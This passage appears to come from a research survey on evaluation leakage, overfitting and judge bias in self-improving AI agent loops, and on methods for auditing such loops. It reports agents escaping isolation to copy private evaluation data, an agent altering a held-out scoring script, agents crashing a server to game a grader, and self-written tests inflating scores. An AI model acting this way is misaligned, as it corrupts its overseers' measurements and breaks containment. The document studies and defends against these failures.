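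A more defensible option is to revise the candidate and test the new version on B. That result is clean, but the team has now had two chances to pass. If neither version is any good, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 10%, so the team should report both audits. Testing the revised version on A instead would also give the team two chances, and the result would not be clean because the first result on A shaped the revision.

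### Candidates built from earlier results

Sun and colleagues call this adaptive dependence, and distinguish it from the errors that come from choosing the best of several candidates or running many tests. Those errors would occur even if every test used new tasks, and a standard correction can handle them. The Bonferroni correction, for instance, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so with 20 tests and an overall level of 5%, each candidate has to pass at the 0.25% level.

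The correction assumes that a useless candidate passes such a test at most 0.25% of the time. This holds if the candidate was fixed without any information about the tasks. But a useless candidate built from earlier results on the same tasks can be very likely to pass.

In a simplified example, a team tries 100 small changes to its agent and measures each one on A with standard error $s$. None of the changes has any true effect, but by chance about 50 look helpful, by $0.8s$ on average. The team combines those 50 into one candidate. If the effects add up and the errors are independent, the candidate appears to be better by $40s$.

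For a combination of 50 changes chosen without looking at A, the standard error would be about $7s$. After correcting for all 101 tests, the significance threshold is 3.3 of these standard errors, or about $23s$. The new candidate easily exceeds this threshold, although it is no better than the agent the team started with. The good and bad luck of 50 changes would normally largely cancel, but the team had already discarded the changes with bad luck.

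Sun and colleagues prove a more general result in which the system that proposes changes receives no scores, only the evaluator's decision to accept or reject each change. Even these decisions are enough to build a useless candidate that passes, unless the required evidence grows with both the number of earlier promotions and the number of tests. Their proof uses continuous scores and a particular class of acceptance rules, so it doesn't cover every pass-or-fail audit.

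The experiments are less alarming than the proof. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest cover. Each run reused one set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples to decide which changes to promote, and a separate set of 50,000 examples to measure the true effect. The table shows results for three of the acceptance rules, with 30 runs at each size.

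| Rule for accepting a change | False promotions, 2,000 examples | False promotions, 10,000 examples | True final gain, 2,000 examples | True final gain, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest positive gain wins | 75 | 71 | 7.04 points | 7.19 points |
| Each comparison tested at 5% | 4 | 3 | 6.45 points | 7.23 points |
| Bonferroni correction for every possible test | 0 | 0 | 2.35 points | 6.90 points |

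With the smaller set, nearly a fifth of the promotions under the first rule were false, but the final system was still much better than the starting one, and the reused set overstated its gain by only 0.43 points. The Bonferroni rule made no false promotions in any of the 60 runs, so its theoretical weakness against adaptive dependence did not appear in these runs. However, with 2,000 examples, it also rejected most of the useful changes.

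In the invented case, one remark could create adaptive dependence. Suppose the team audits checkpoint 5 on A, and an engineer mentions that the new search tool seems to have hurt performance. The loop drops the tool, and checkpoints 6 to 20 all depend on that decision. Even if the team doesn't use A again until the end of the run, the test of checkpoint 20 won't be independent, because A has already influenced how that checkpoint was developed. The protocol therefore runs the intermediate checkpoints on A only after the loop has ended.

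### Development gains that shrank outside the loop

When a search is built around a score, that score can rise much more than results on outside benchmarks. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that rewrites a coding agent after studying where it failed. When choosing a version's next task, the loop can favor tasks that some earlier version failed, which concentrates the search on the hard parts of a small set. Accuracy rose from 50.8% to 93.3% on the 60 development tasks, but by only 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro and 13.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual, bug-fixing benchmarks held out from the search. Chen and colleagues report that an agent evolved with an earlier method, HGM, lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro.

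*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop that edits an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around a fixed model. The paper identifies three ways such a loop can raise its score without making the agent better elsewhere: it can write in details of the benchmark, keep changes that scored well by luck, or add complexity that helps only on the development tasks. The paper's method, also called RRSI, tries to limit all three. A model reads each proposed edit before scoring and rejects any that contain task names or answers. The loop also estimates the noise in its scores by running the unchanged harness several times, and it allows fewer edits per proposal as the run goes on.

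The version without these restrictions reached the highest development score of any arm, 92.8. It averaged 40.3 on outside benchmarks, which Chen and colleagues note was within a point of the starting harness's score. The development and outside scores come from different tasks and can't be compared directly, but almost none of the development gain carried over. With the restrictions, the harness improved on every held-out test in all three areas that Xia and colleagues tried. A loop can therefore reuse its development tasks many times and still produce general improvements, if its rules for keeping changes are strict enough.

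*A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes a system that post-trained a 30-billion-parameter language model without human involvement, over four rounds and several weeks. The system used a public leaderboard inside its loop. Its development metric reached record highs while the external target did not improve. The paper doesn't present the result as evidence of recursive self-improvement.

Narrow development tests seem to make matters worse. In Anthropic's experiment, one group of agents developed recipes using a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. The winning recipe closed 70.9% of the gap between the starting model's score and the best possible score on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed only 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). The researchers concluded that the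 recipe had adapted to surface features of the benchmark rather than memorized its questions.

ECG-RSI, another case in the census, is a loop for models that read electrocardiograms. Over three rounds, it cut the error rate on its feedback set from 39.63% to 21.33%. The gains on seven external benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points in the first round to 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, when three of the seven benchmarks got worse. Somebody watching only the feedback set would have had good reason to continue. But if the team had stopped the run because of the external scores, those benchmarks would no longer have been an independent test of the model it stopped at.

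In 24 of the 114 studies in their census, Chen and colleagues found reports of development gains that carried over only partly or not at all. That proportion is not a failure rate, because 64 of the 90 studies that call their own loop RSI don't report development and audit scores in a form that would reveal a divergence. In six of the 24, the divergence concerned a baseline, a stripped-down version or a rejected candidate, not the proposed method.

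All these loops overfitted to development signals, which they were supposed to use, so none of them shows an audit spoiled because a team consulted it too often. Some of the shrinkage also reflects the change of tasks rather than overfitting. The cases still matter for audits because a sealed partition becomes a development signal once its scores steer the search. The harm depends on how often that happens and how detailed the scores are. An engineer who sees two overall scores from A learns far less than a loop that studies every failure on 60 tasks.

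### Evidence that reuse often does little harm

Machine-learning researchers have reused public test sets for years, and the results have held up better than theory predicts. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes how Recht and colleagues built new test sets in 2019 for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures. Accuracy was noticeably lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old ones had largely carried over. In the same year, Roelofs and colleagues compared public leaderboards with final results in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

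One explanation is that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, which is the correlation that halves the bias in the example of the 20 checkpoints. Bertran and colleagues propose another explanation, that successful strategies are compressible. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores, but the final strategy is often a short list of familiar choices, such as network type, optimizer and batch size, and a list that short can carry only a little information about the test set.

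They start from a known bound. Suppose the final model depends on the validation data only through a message, and the set $\mathcal{M}$ of possible messages was fixed in advance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between the model's measured and true error rates is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of validation examples. Fewer possible messages mean a smaller gap.

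Their first experiment limits what comes out of the search. On eight tasks, including image classification and language modeling, an AI agent searched for better models using numerical validation scores. Each time it reached a new best score, a second agent condensed the strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or parts of words). A third agent received only this prompt and the training data, and tried to reproduce the result. With 32 tokens, it came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. With an empty prompt, it recovered only the first iteration's performance, so the short prompts carried useful information.

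In the second experiment, the agent learned only whether each new model had beaten the best so far, not its score. On all eight tasks, this agent matched or slightly outperformed the one that saw full scores, measured on data neither had seen. On the five classification tasks, validation and held-out accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points.

Bertran and colleagues also checked that results can fail the compression test. They gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. An agent working from a 128-token prompt could not reproduce the results at any of those 38 checkpoints, because compression lost the gains that depended on particular validation examples. It also fell short at 6 of the other 64.

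This is good evidence that a loop can consult a large selection partition many times and still make real progress, as long as it receives only overall scores. It also suggests that a few overall scores from A, seen by accident, may have done little damage. But the best of 20 audit scores is still biased. The reproduction test counts a result within 5% of the original as a match, which is 3 points for a success rate of 60%, so it could miss the 2.3-point selection bias in the invented case. Whether that bias matters depends on the claim, and a team that wants to show a gain of 3 points can't ignore it.

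The formal guarantee for the short prompts also covers only the model rebuilt from the prompt, not the one the search produced. A self-improving coding agent may carry forward long memory files and hundreds of lines of new code, which have plenty of room for details of particular tasks. Nobody has shown that such an agent would keep its performance if compressed to 32 tokens. The argument doesn't apply if the underlying model saw the test data in its original training, because that information doesn't pass through the prompt.

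Sample size is a further limit, because the validation sets in these experiments held at least 5,000 examples and A has 400 tasks. For a checkpoint chosen in advance, the bound at 95% confidence on 400 tasks is 6.8 points. If the team uses A to choose among 20 checkpoints that were built without it, the bound rises to 9.1 points. For a strategy that depends on A through a 32-token message, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound is about 69 points, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this version of the bound is loose, since real prompts use only a small part of the vocabulary. Even so, for a partition the size of A, the argument that reuse is harmless has to rest on experience with much larger test sets.

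## What counts as leakage

Information about A can reach the next candidate through a crash report, a memory file or a remark in a meeting, as well as through audit scores. Each route leaves different traces. No published source classifies all of these leaks, so the table below is inferred from the access rules that researchers set for several 2026 experiments, applied to the invented coding agent.

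| What escapes | Route to the candidate | Example | Sign it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and labels | The loop opens the files or trains on a copy | A search tool indexes the folder that holds A, and checkpoint 10 gains a rule for one repository in it | File reads in the access log; names or patches that occur only in A |
| Scores, including a bare pass or fail | The loop reads a result and adjusts its next proposal | A results file lands in the loop's input folder, and the next proposal undoes the latest change | The file among the loop's inputs; a change of direction that the selection scores don't explain |
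| Error messages and logs | The loop reads output that the audit shares with it | A crash report from the audit names a failing test and the value it expected | The same text in the log and in a prompt or a piece of code |
| Decisions based on scores | The loop inherits the decision without seeing the score | The team restarts the run from checkpoint 11 because checkpoint 12 did badly on A | A restart, promotion or stop with no reason in the selection record |
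| Derived material: caches, memories, skills, summaries | The agent writes notes during the audit, and later versions inherit them | Lessons that checkpoint 5 wrote while working on A stay in the live memory | Entries dated during the audit, or with no source among the development tasks |
| What people learn from failures | They change the agent, the loop or the claim | An engineer sees timeouts in A and gives the agent's test script more time | Often none in the software, except an edit soon after someone shared the results |

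The recipient of a leak matters as much as its content. A leak to the promotion rule can change only which version survives, while a leak to the agent can change its code and memory. A leak to a person can change anything, including the claim.

### Tasks, labels and logs

*EvoSkill v2* (Huang, Nama and Alzubi, 2026) describes a system in which one agent, the evolver, rewrites the instructions (skills) that another agent uses on its tasks. The paper warns that an optimizer with access to its test tasks could read them, or drop the ones it fails, and that the run would look no different from a successful one. The score can't reveal such a leak, so the evidence has to come from outside the optimization loop, such as an access log that the optimizer can't edit.

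Huang and colleagues send the training attempts and their scores to the evolver's machine but keep attempts on validation and test tasks off it. This separation can fail against capable agents. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reported that its agents got past isolation controls during evaluations in July 2026 and copied some private evaluation data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also examines the incident.

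Labels on test tasks can leak information about the test set even if they don't reveal any answers. *EvoAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, labels each test task with the ability it requires. One of its comparison methods, Anchor Skill, uses these labels to pick a skill for each test task. The text of every skill comes from training tasks, but the choice of skill depends on the test set. Anchor Skill serves as a diagnostic reference, and the automatic methods that the benchmark evaluates do not receive the labels.

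Error messages can contain part of an answer, such as the output required to pass a test. Some researchers therefore withhold an audit's records as well as its scores. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the agents that rewrite the harness receive neither scores nor trajectories (step-by-step records of attempts) from the held-out tasks.

Huang and colleagues measured how much an optimizer gains from such detail. They ran three skill optimizers on SpreadsheetBench v2, a benchmark of Excel editing tasks, and varied the feedback on training tasks. The agent then attempted 104 held-out tasks three times each. Without skills, it passed 81 of the 312 attempts.

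| Optimizer | Passes after detailed feedback | Passes after pass-or-fail feedback |
|---|---|---|
| EvoSkill v2 | 126 | 105 |
| SkillBoost | 101 | 85 |
| SkillOpt | 102 | 107 |

Detailed feedback, such as the wrong cells with their expected values, helped two of the three optimizers. But EvoSkill v2 got more than half of its improvement even when the evolver received only a pass or fail for each training attempt. This shows that a team can't treat a bare pass or fail as harmless, although it doesn't measure leakage, because the evolver was learning legitimately from training tasks. EvoSkill v2 was also run only once per condition.

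### Scores and the decisions based on them

How much a result can give away depends on how many different results were possible. The bound that Bertran and colleagues use for the gap between measured and true performance makes this concrete. Applied to 400 independent tasks at 95% confidence, it gives these ceilings:

| What the candidate's makers learn from A | Possible messages | Largest gap the bound allows |
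|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 6.8 points |
| One pass or fail for the whole audit | 2 | 7.4 points |
| One overall score | 401 | 11.0 points |
| A pass or fail for each of 20 checkpoints | $2^{20}$ | 14.8 points |
| An overall score for each of 20 checkpoints | $401^{20}$ | 39.3 points |
| A pass or fail on each of the 400 tasks | $2^{400}$ | 59.3 points |

These are worst cases, and Bertran and colleagues observed far smaller gaps when agents received only overall scores. The ranking is still useful. Twenty verdicts can reveal more information than a single precise score, and a list of failed tasks can reveal far more than either. For a log full of error messages, so many messages are possible that the bound gives no useful limit.

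A decision based on a score can leak that score to a self-improvement loop even if the loop is never given the number. Sun and colleagues' proof about accept-or-reject decisions involves this kind of leak.

Under the rule in *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, only results from the tasks open to the self-improvement loop may inform the loop's proposals, selection, memory updates and stopping decisions. The researchers still measured every round on the held-out tasks, which is compatible with the rule as long as nobody acts on those results before the run ends.

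### Memories, skills and people

An agent that takes notes can leak the audit to later versions of itself, so the coding agent's protocol audits isolated copies. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) also tests copies of the stored memories or skills. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) switches off reflection and learning from experience during the test, and keeps the held-out trajectories and feedback out of later updates.

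Derived material is hard to recognize because it may contain no text from the task it came from. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) compares methods that agents use to write their own skills. Of 36 skills produced by existing methods, 10 made the agent perform worse on test tasks than it did with no skill. The skills that transferred worst contained fixes for single training tasks, written as rules for every task.

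A fix learned from A could take the same form. An instruction to rebuild the index before running any test may come from a single audit task, but it contains no name or string from A, so a search for copied text would miss it. Reading the instruction may not help much either, since the researchers found it hard to tell from the content of a single edit whether it was useful. Recording the task that prompted each memory entry is a more reliable precaution.

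People can carry any of these kinds of information, and they can change a running loop a great deal. In the robotics loop that never completed its target task, Chen and colleagues report about two human repairs to the harness for every skill change the loop accepted. Nothing suggests that those repairs drew on audit results.

The *EvoAgentBench* protocol limits access to test data by role. The curator sees every test answer and trace while building the benchmark but passes none of them to the methods under test. By the same logic, an auditor who has read the failures in A should not help debug the coding agent.

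### A test for doubtful cases

Leakage has occurred only if the candidate, the choice of candidate or the claim could have been different had the audit partition held other tasks. This test is an inference from Lonkar's condition that the team freeze the candidate before anyone draws the audit sample. Under that condition, exchanging one sample for another can change only the score. The test uses "could" because a team rarely knows what actually influenced a decision.

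Suppose a server crashes while checkpoint 14 is working on a task in A, and the team repeats the task. This isn't leakage, because the candidate was already frozen and the plan already contained a rule for server faults, so the candidate and the comparison would have been the same with other tasks. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of self-improving agents on business tasks, likewise treats a failure to recover an interrupted container as unrelated to the agent's ability.

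A rerun counts as leakage if the team asks for it because the score looked poor, since the results on A then influence which score the team reports. The team also has to check whether the agent caused the crash, for example by using up the server's memory. If it did, a rerun would erase a real failure. The rerun must start from the frozen copy, because the agent may have left notes about the task during the interrupted attempt.

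Fixing a grader bug after seeing the scores can be leakage. Say checkpoint 14 solves 248 tasks in A and the starting version solves 236, a gain of 3 points. An engineer reads checkpoint 14's failures and finds eight correct patches that the grader rejected over a blank line. Accepting them raises the gain to 5 points, but nobody has checked the starting version's failures for the same error. Checkpoint 14 was frozen, so it isn't contaminated, but the grader changed in response to what the engineer saw in A. Other tasks might never have exposed the bug, so information from A has affected the claim.

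Lonkar requires the team to freeze the reference grading procedure, including its rubric and version, before anyone examines the confirmatory results. The correction may still be right, and a sensible way to make it is to have someone who doesn't know which version wrote which patch define the new rule, then regrade all 800 attempts and publish both sets of scores. Chen and colleagues recommend recording what changed in an evaluator, why it changed, who authorized the change, and the scores on a fixed reference before and after.

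If the team announces checkpoint 14's score on partition A after freezing the checkpoint, the announcement can't affect that score, provided that the analysis is also fixed and every planned run is complete. But it can affect checkpoint 21 if the team builds that checkpoint after the announcement, so A could be contaminated for checkpoint 21 while still being clean for checkpoint 14. Whether a partition has leaked therefore depends on which candidate or claim it is used to test.

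Suppose A consists of 400 tasks from a public benchmark, and the underlying model saw the whole benchmark in its original training. This is leakage, and it affects all 20 checkpoints. The team would miss it if they only imagined drawing a different 400 tasks from the same benchmark, because that swap leaves the training data, and therefore the candidate, unchanged. The imagined swap has to replace every copy of a task, including copies older than the audit. The model would then have trained on other solutions and would have different weights.

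Leakage affects the comparison with the starting version less than it affects the score, since both versions use the same model. The comparison can still be misleading, because a better search tool might raise the score just by helping the model recognize a repository and recall the published fix.

Finally, suppose a second team hears that checkpoint 14 did well on A because of its new search tool, and copies the tool. With other tasks in A, a different tool might have looked best, so A is no longer an independent test of the second team's agent, even though that team never opened a file. The team can still test the agent on its own tasks, and A remains clean for any agent it froze before hearing the news. A rumor that checkpoint 14 "passed" might also encourage the second team to continue in the same direction. Different tasks in A could have changed that decision too, but the rumor carries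 very little information. Asking whether different tasks could have changed the agent shows only whether a route for leakage exists, so the team has to judge the likely damage separately.

### Faults that fresh tasks don't cure

A score can mislead even when nothing has leaked. *GDPevo* separates answer leakage from template reuse, scoring artifacts and execution failures. These problems need different remedies. Fresh tasks remove the effect of a leak, but if the grader is at fault, the same false gain will appear on the fresh tasks and look like confirmation.

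Chen and colleagues prove how this happens when the audit's grader shares errors with the judge that guided the loop. They split the judge's error on a system $c$ into a systematic bias $b(c)$, such as a preference for long or plausible answers, and noise $\varepsilon(c)$. The audit's error contains a share $\lambda$ of the same bias, plus a remainder $\xi(c)$:

$$e(c) = b(c) + \varepsilon(c), \qquad \alpha(c) = \lambda\, b(c) + \xi(c)$$

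If the grader's errors are unrelated to the bias, $\lambda$ is 0. If the audit uses the same judge in the same way, $\lambda$ is 1. The proposition assumes that the remainder averages zero for every system the loop could select. Subtracting the first system's audit score from the last one's then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{audited gain}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{true gain}] = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[b(S_{\text{final}}) - b(s_0)\right]$$

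The right-hand side doesn't depend on whether the tasks were sealed. If $\lambda$ isn't negative and every accepted change raises the bias by at least $\delta$, the audit overstates the gain by at least $\lambda\delta$ times the expected number of accepted changes. With seven accepted changes that each add one point of bias, and a grader that shares half of that bias, the false gain is 3.5 points, which exceeds the 3-point margin in the coding agent's protocol. The result assumes a linear model and a common scale for both scores, so it explains the mechanism but doesn't predict the size of the error in a real loop.

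Zhou (2026) measured a large effect of this kind in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote four answers to each school math question and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Training then pushed it toward the answers it had accepted and away from those it had rejected. After two rounds, the model's judge accepted 94% of its answers to 1,319 test questions, up from 72%. A hidden check against the correct answers showed that accuracy had stayed at about 20%.

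Nothing had leaked, because the training and test questions did not overlap and the answer key never entered a prompt or the training signal. Yet a team that graded this sealed test with the model's own judge would have reported a 22-point gain. The judge's scores did not inflate in a control run that rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval.

Replacing the judge with one from another model family didn't solve the problem. The table shows the share of the model's wrong answers that each judge accepted before and after the model trained on its own judgments.

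| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (Qwen3-4B) | 65% | 91% |
| A larger model from the same family (Qwen3-14B) | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

Chen and colleagues cite the study as a case in which $\lambda$ is above zero across model families. They add that a team can estimate $\lambda$ only against a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias, such as executable tests or a panel of experts with measured agreement. Zhou found that it was effective to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers in a 128-question test, compared with 71.9% when Zhou only told it to recompute the result. This method works only if the judge can solve the task.

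Zhou found the 22-point inflation under unusual conditions, with an answer format that suppressed the model's reasoning and kept its accuracy low. The gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so there is less room for inflation when the model is usually right. With step-by-step reasoning, the gap was 9 to 13 points. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, the judge's scores inflated in three of five runs.

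Selecting outputs with a model judge can also inflate scores on coding tasks. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and kept the one the judge preferred. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the pass rate on hidden unit tests grew from 20 percentage points with one program to 59 with 16, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. A coding audit that uses a model to judge patches could therefore report progress that would not show up in test results.

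Other systems show milder versions of the same dependence. In MASS, one model serves as agent, evaluator and optimizer. Chen and colleagues report that its scores rose under model judges but fell on two benchmarks with executable tests, from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1. The Red Queen Gödel Machine includes its own evolved grader on the panel that scores its mathematical proofs. Without that grader, its prover no longer beat a human-engineered baseline, scoring 4.03 against 4.08. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the results with and without the grader.

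An invalid measurement is a different fault, in which the grader checks the wrong thing. An earlier version of EvoSkill v2 found that the SpreadsheetBench grader compared the values stored beside the formulas without recalculating them, and it wrote a skill telling the agent to repair the formula text and leave the stored values alone. Isolation had worked, but the score was still wrong. In the robotics loop, the test for reaching an object used a spherical boundary, and the robot learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. Chen and colleagues also list a case in which an agent evolved by AIDE² altered a held-out scoring script.

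In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched past evaluation logs at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation for cheating by AI agents. They use "grader gaming" for exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and "solution contamination" for reaching information that improperly reveals the answer, such as a published walkthrough. In at least 4.8% of logs from one internal security benchmark, agents succeeded through grader gaming, by crashing a server instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability. Agents succeeded through solution contamination in at least 0.3% of logs from the security benchmark Cybench and 0.1% from SWE-bench Verified.

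Solution contamination can later become leakage. If frozen checkpoint 14 looks up a published fix while working on A, the measurement is invalid and the checkpoint itself is unchanged. But if the agent saves that fix to a memory that checkpoint 15 inherits, information from A has leaked into the next candidate.

To tell a grading fault from a leak, the team can rescore the saved outputs from A with an independent grader, such as a new set of executable tests. If the gain disappears, the original grader was at fault. If the gain remains on A but is much smaller on comparable fresh tasks, leakage or luck is the more likely explanation.

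## Audits designed to be queried repeatedly

A one-time audit informs one decision, so a loop that makes hundreds of decisions would need hundreds of fresh partitions of hidden tasks. Several researchers have instead designed methods that query the same hidden tasks many times. These methods reveal very little with each query, and some also require stronger evidence as the number of queries grows.

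### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Two such methods date from 2015. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues put a program between the analyst and the hidden data. The analyst asks for an average, such as a model's accuracy, and the program computes it on both the training data and the hidden data. If the two results are close, the program returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing new about the hidden data. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the hidden average with random noise added. The program gives a fixed number of these noisy answers and then stops answering altogether. An analyst who isn't overfitting can therefore ask a great many questions.

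Blum and Hardt designed *The Ladder* for competition leaderboards. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the contestant's previous best by more than a set step, and it rounds that score to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise it keeps showing the previous best. A contestant who keeps resubmitting small variations, hoping for a lucky result, therefore learns almost nothing from most attempts.

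Both methods keep reported scores close to their true values. A self-improvement loop must also test whether each change it keeps is a real improvement, which is a different statistical problem.

### REUSE: paying for every possible history

Sun and colleagues designed REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution) for this problem. It ensures that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every change the loop promotes over a whole run is a true improvement.

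In each round, the loop proposes $K$ candidates, and REUSE compares each one with the incumbent on a fixed hidden set. REUSE returns only the identity of the promoted candidate, if any, without scores or a list of failed tasks. The loop can use its development data freely.

The guarantee rests on two assumptions:

1. The hidden tasks are independent random draws from the kind of task the claim is about, and they had no influence on the starting system, the development data or the proposer's random choices.
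2. After that, information from the hidden tasks reaches the proposer only through earlier promotion decisions.

Under these assumptions, each possible sequence of decisions leads to exactly one set of candidates, so in principle someone could list every candidate before the hidden tasks are drawn. Adaptive dependence then becomes an ordinary problem of testing many fixed candidates. REUSE solves it by dividing the permitted error among all of them, including those the loop never builds.

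For pass-or-fail tasks, each comparison is a paired sign test. It ignores tasks that both versions pass or both fail. Suppose the versions disagree on $M$ tasks and the candidate wins $n_+$ of these. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins each disagreement with probability at most one half, so the p-value is

$$\pi(n_+, M) = P\left(\text{Bin}(M, \tfrac{1}{2}) \ge n_+\right)$$

This is the chance of at least $n_+$ heads in $M$ fair coin tosses.

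Before round $t$, a loop that has made $p$ promotions could have made them in any $p$ of the $t-1$ earlier rounds, and each time it could have promoted any of $K$ candidates. This gives $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible histories. With the weights that Sun and colleagues use, each candidate in round $t$ gets the error level

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}$$

The terms in $t$ and $p$ spread the budget over all rounds and promotion counts, the binomial coefficient and $K^p$ account for the possible histories, and the last factor of $K$ accounts for the choice within the round. The levels sum to at most $\alpha$ across all these possibilities. The sign test uses half of each level, and a lower bound on the size of the gain uses the other half.

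The price rises quickly with the number of rounds and promotions. Sun and colleagues approximate the smallest gain that the test can reliably detect as

$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of hidden tasks and $d$ is the share on which the two versions disagree. The table applies this to $\alpha = 0.05$, eight candidates per round and 20% disagreement.

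| | Round 1, no promotions yet | Round 10, after two promotions |
|---|---|---|
| Possible histories | 1 | 2,304 |
| Error level per candidate | about 0.0016 | about 2 in a billion |
| Smallest detectable gain, 2,000 tasks | 3.8 points | 6.4 points |
| Smallest detectable gain, 400 tasks | 8.5 points | 14.4 points |

The formula describes very large sets, and the exact test is slightly more lenient. If two versions disagree on 80 of 400 tasks, the candidate must win 55 of those 80 in round 1, and 67 in round 10 after two promotions. A single planned test at the 5% level would require 48 wins.

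A loop can reduce this effect by using development data to choose one candidate for each query. Then $K$ is 1, and $t$ counts only the queries. On the fourth query after two promotions, the smallest detectable gain is 4.5 points with 2,000 tasks and 10.1 points with 400.

### How REUSE performed

Sun and colleagues included REUSE in their forest-cover experiment. With 2,000 hidden examples, the rule with the highest error rate, a search that built each round's proposals from one of its four best versions so far, made 89 false promotions out of 429 (20.7%). None of REUSE's 97 promotions with 2,000 hidden examples was false, nor were any of its 177 with 10,000.

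This caution barely reduced final performance. REUSE improved accuracy by 7.02 points with the smaller set and 7.19 with the larger, compared with 7.04 and 7.23 for the best competing rule at each size. These differences are well within the variation between runs.

However, the competing rules tested candidates on the hidden set in every round, while REUSE first screened its proposals on 20,000 development examples. In a separate check with ten runs, REUSE queried the hidden set only about four times per run. Some of its success may therefore come from the screening. A variant that queried the hidden set in every round also made no false promotions, but it promoted fewer changes per run than the main version (1.0 versus 3.2 with 2,000 examples, and 3.3 versus 5.9 with 10,000).

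Another experiment shows that the hidden test also mattered. Sun and colleagues cut the development set to 500 examples and lowered the screening threshold so that more bad candidates reached the test. Over ten runs, REUSE rejected all nine candidates that brought no gain and made 47 true promotions. Without the hidden test, the same loop made six false promotions across five of the ten runs.

REUSE also produces a guaranteed minimum for the total gain. Adding up the lower bounds for individual promotions gives a loose bound, because each one includes its own safety margin. Comparing the final system directly with the starting one gives a tighter bound, but uses a separate error allowance. With 2,000 examples, the summed bound averaged 0.92 points and the direct bound 3.10, for a true gain of 7.02. With 10,000, they averaged 2.67 and 5.33, for a true gain of 7.19. Neither bound exceeded the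 measured gain in any of the 60 runs.

The coding agent's team could not simply apply REUSE to partition A. The sign test assumes that the 400 tasks are independent, but they come from 40 repositories, ten from each, so the true error rate could be higher than the stated one. The test also shows only that a gain is above zero, while the team's protocol requires a gain of at least 3 points. One version of REUSE does test for a minimum gain, but it needs even stronger evidence. Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on one classification task and left coding agents to future work.

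### SEAL: a hidden gate that returns one bit

Some self-improving agents write the tests that decide whether their changes are kept. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write programs to play Atari games and revise their tests as they work. Without protection, all 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-assigned score of at least 0.70 out of 1, but 15 of the final programs scored below the reference score for random play.

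A better rule for reading the agent's own evidence can't always fix this. Guo and colleagues show that any gate based only on what the agent can see satisfies

$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance of rejecting a sound change and $\beta$ the chance of accepting a harmful one. $\mathrm{TV}$ measures how much the visible evidence differs between sound and harmful changes, from 0 (identical) to 1 (fully distinguishable). If $\mathrm{TV}$ is 0.2, at least one of the error rates is 40% or more.

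Their remedy is SEAL (Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop), which adds a test that the agent can neither write nor read. In every round, SEAL scores the incumbent and the candidate on hidden games. It accepts the candidate if

$$c_t \ge b_t - \max(\delta_{\min},\, \rho|b_t|)$$

where $b_t$ is the incumbent's score, $c_t$ the candidate's, and $\delta_{\min}$ and $\rho$ set the tolerated loss. The agent learns only whether the gate accepted the change. After a rejection, SEAL restores both the old program and the old tests. Guo and colleagues call the hidden test an audit, but its result decides promotions, so it is a hidden gate.

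The table shows average final scores in the game Breakout after ten rounds, with three runs per cell. The scores come from a separate evaluation that did not influence the loop.

| Model | No protection | SEAL | Same gate, scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
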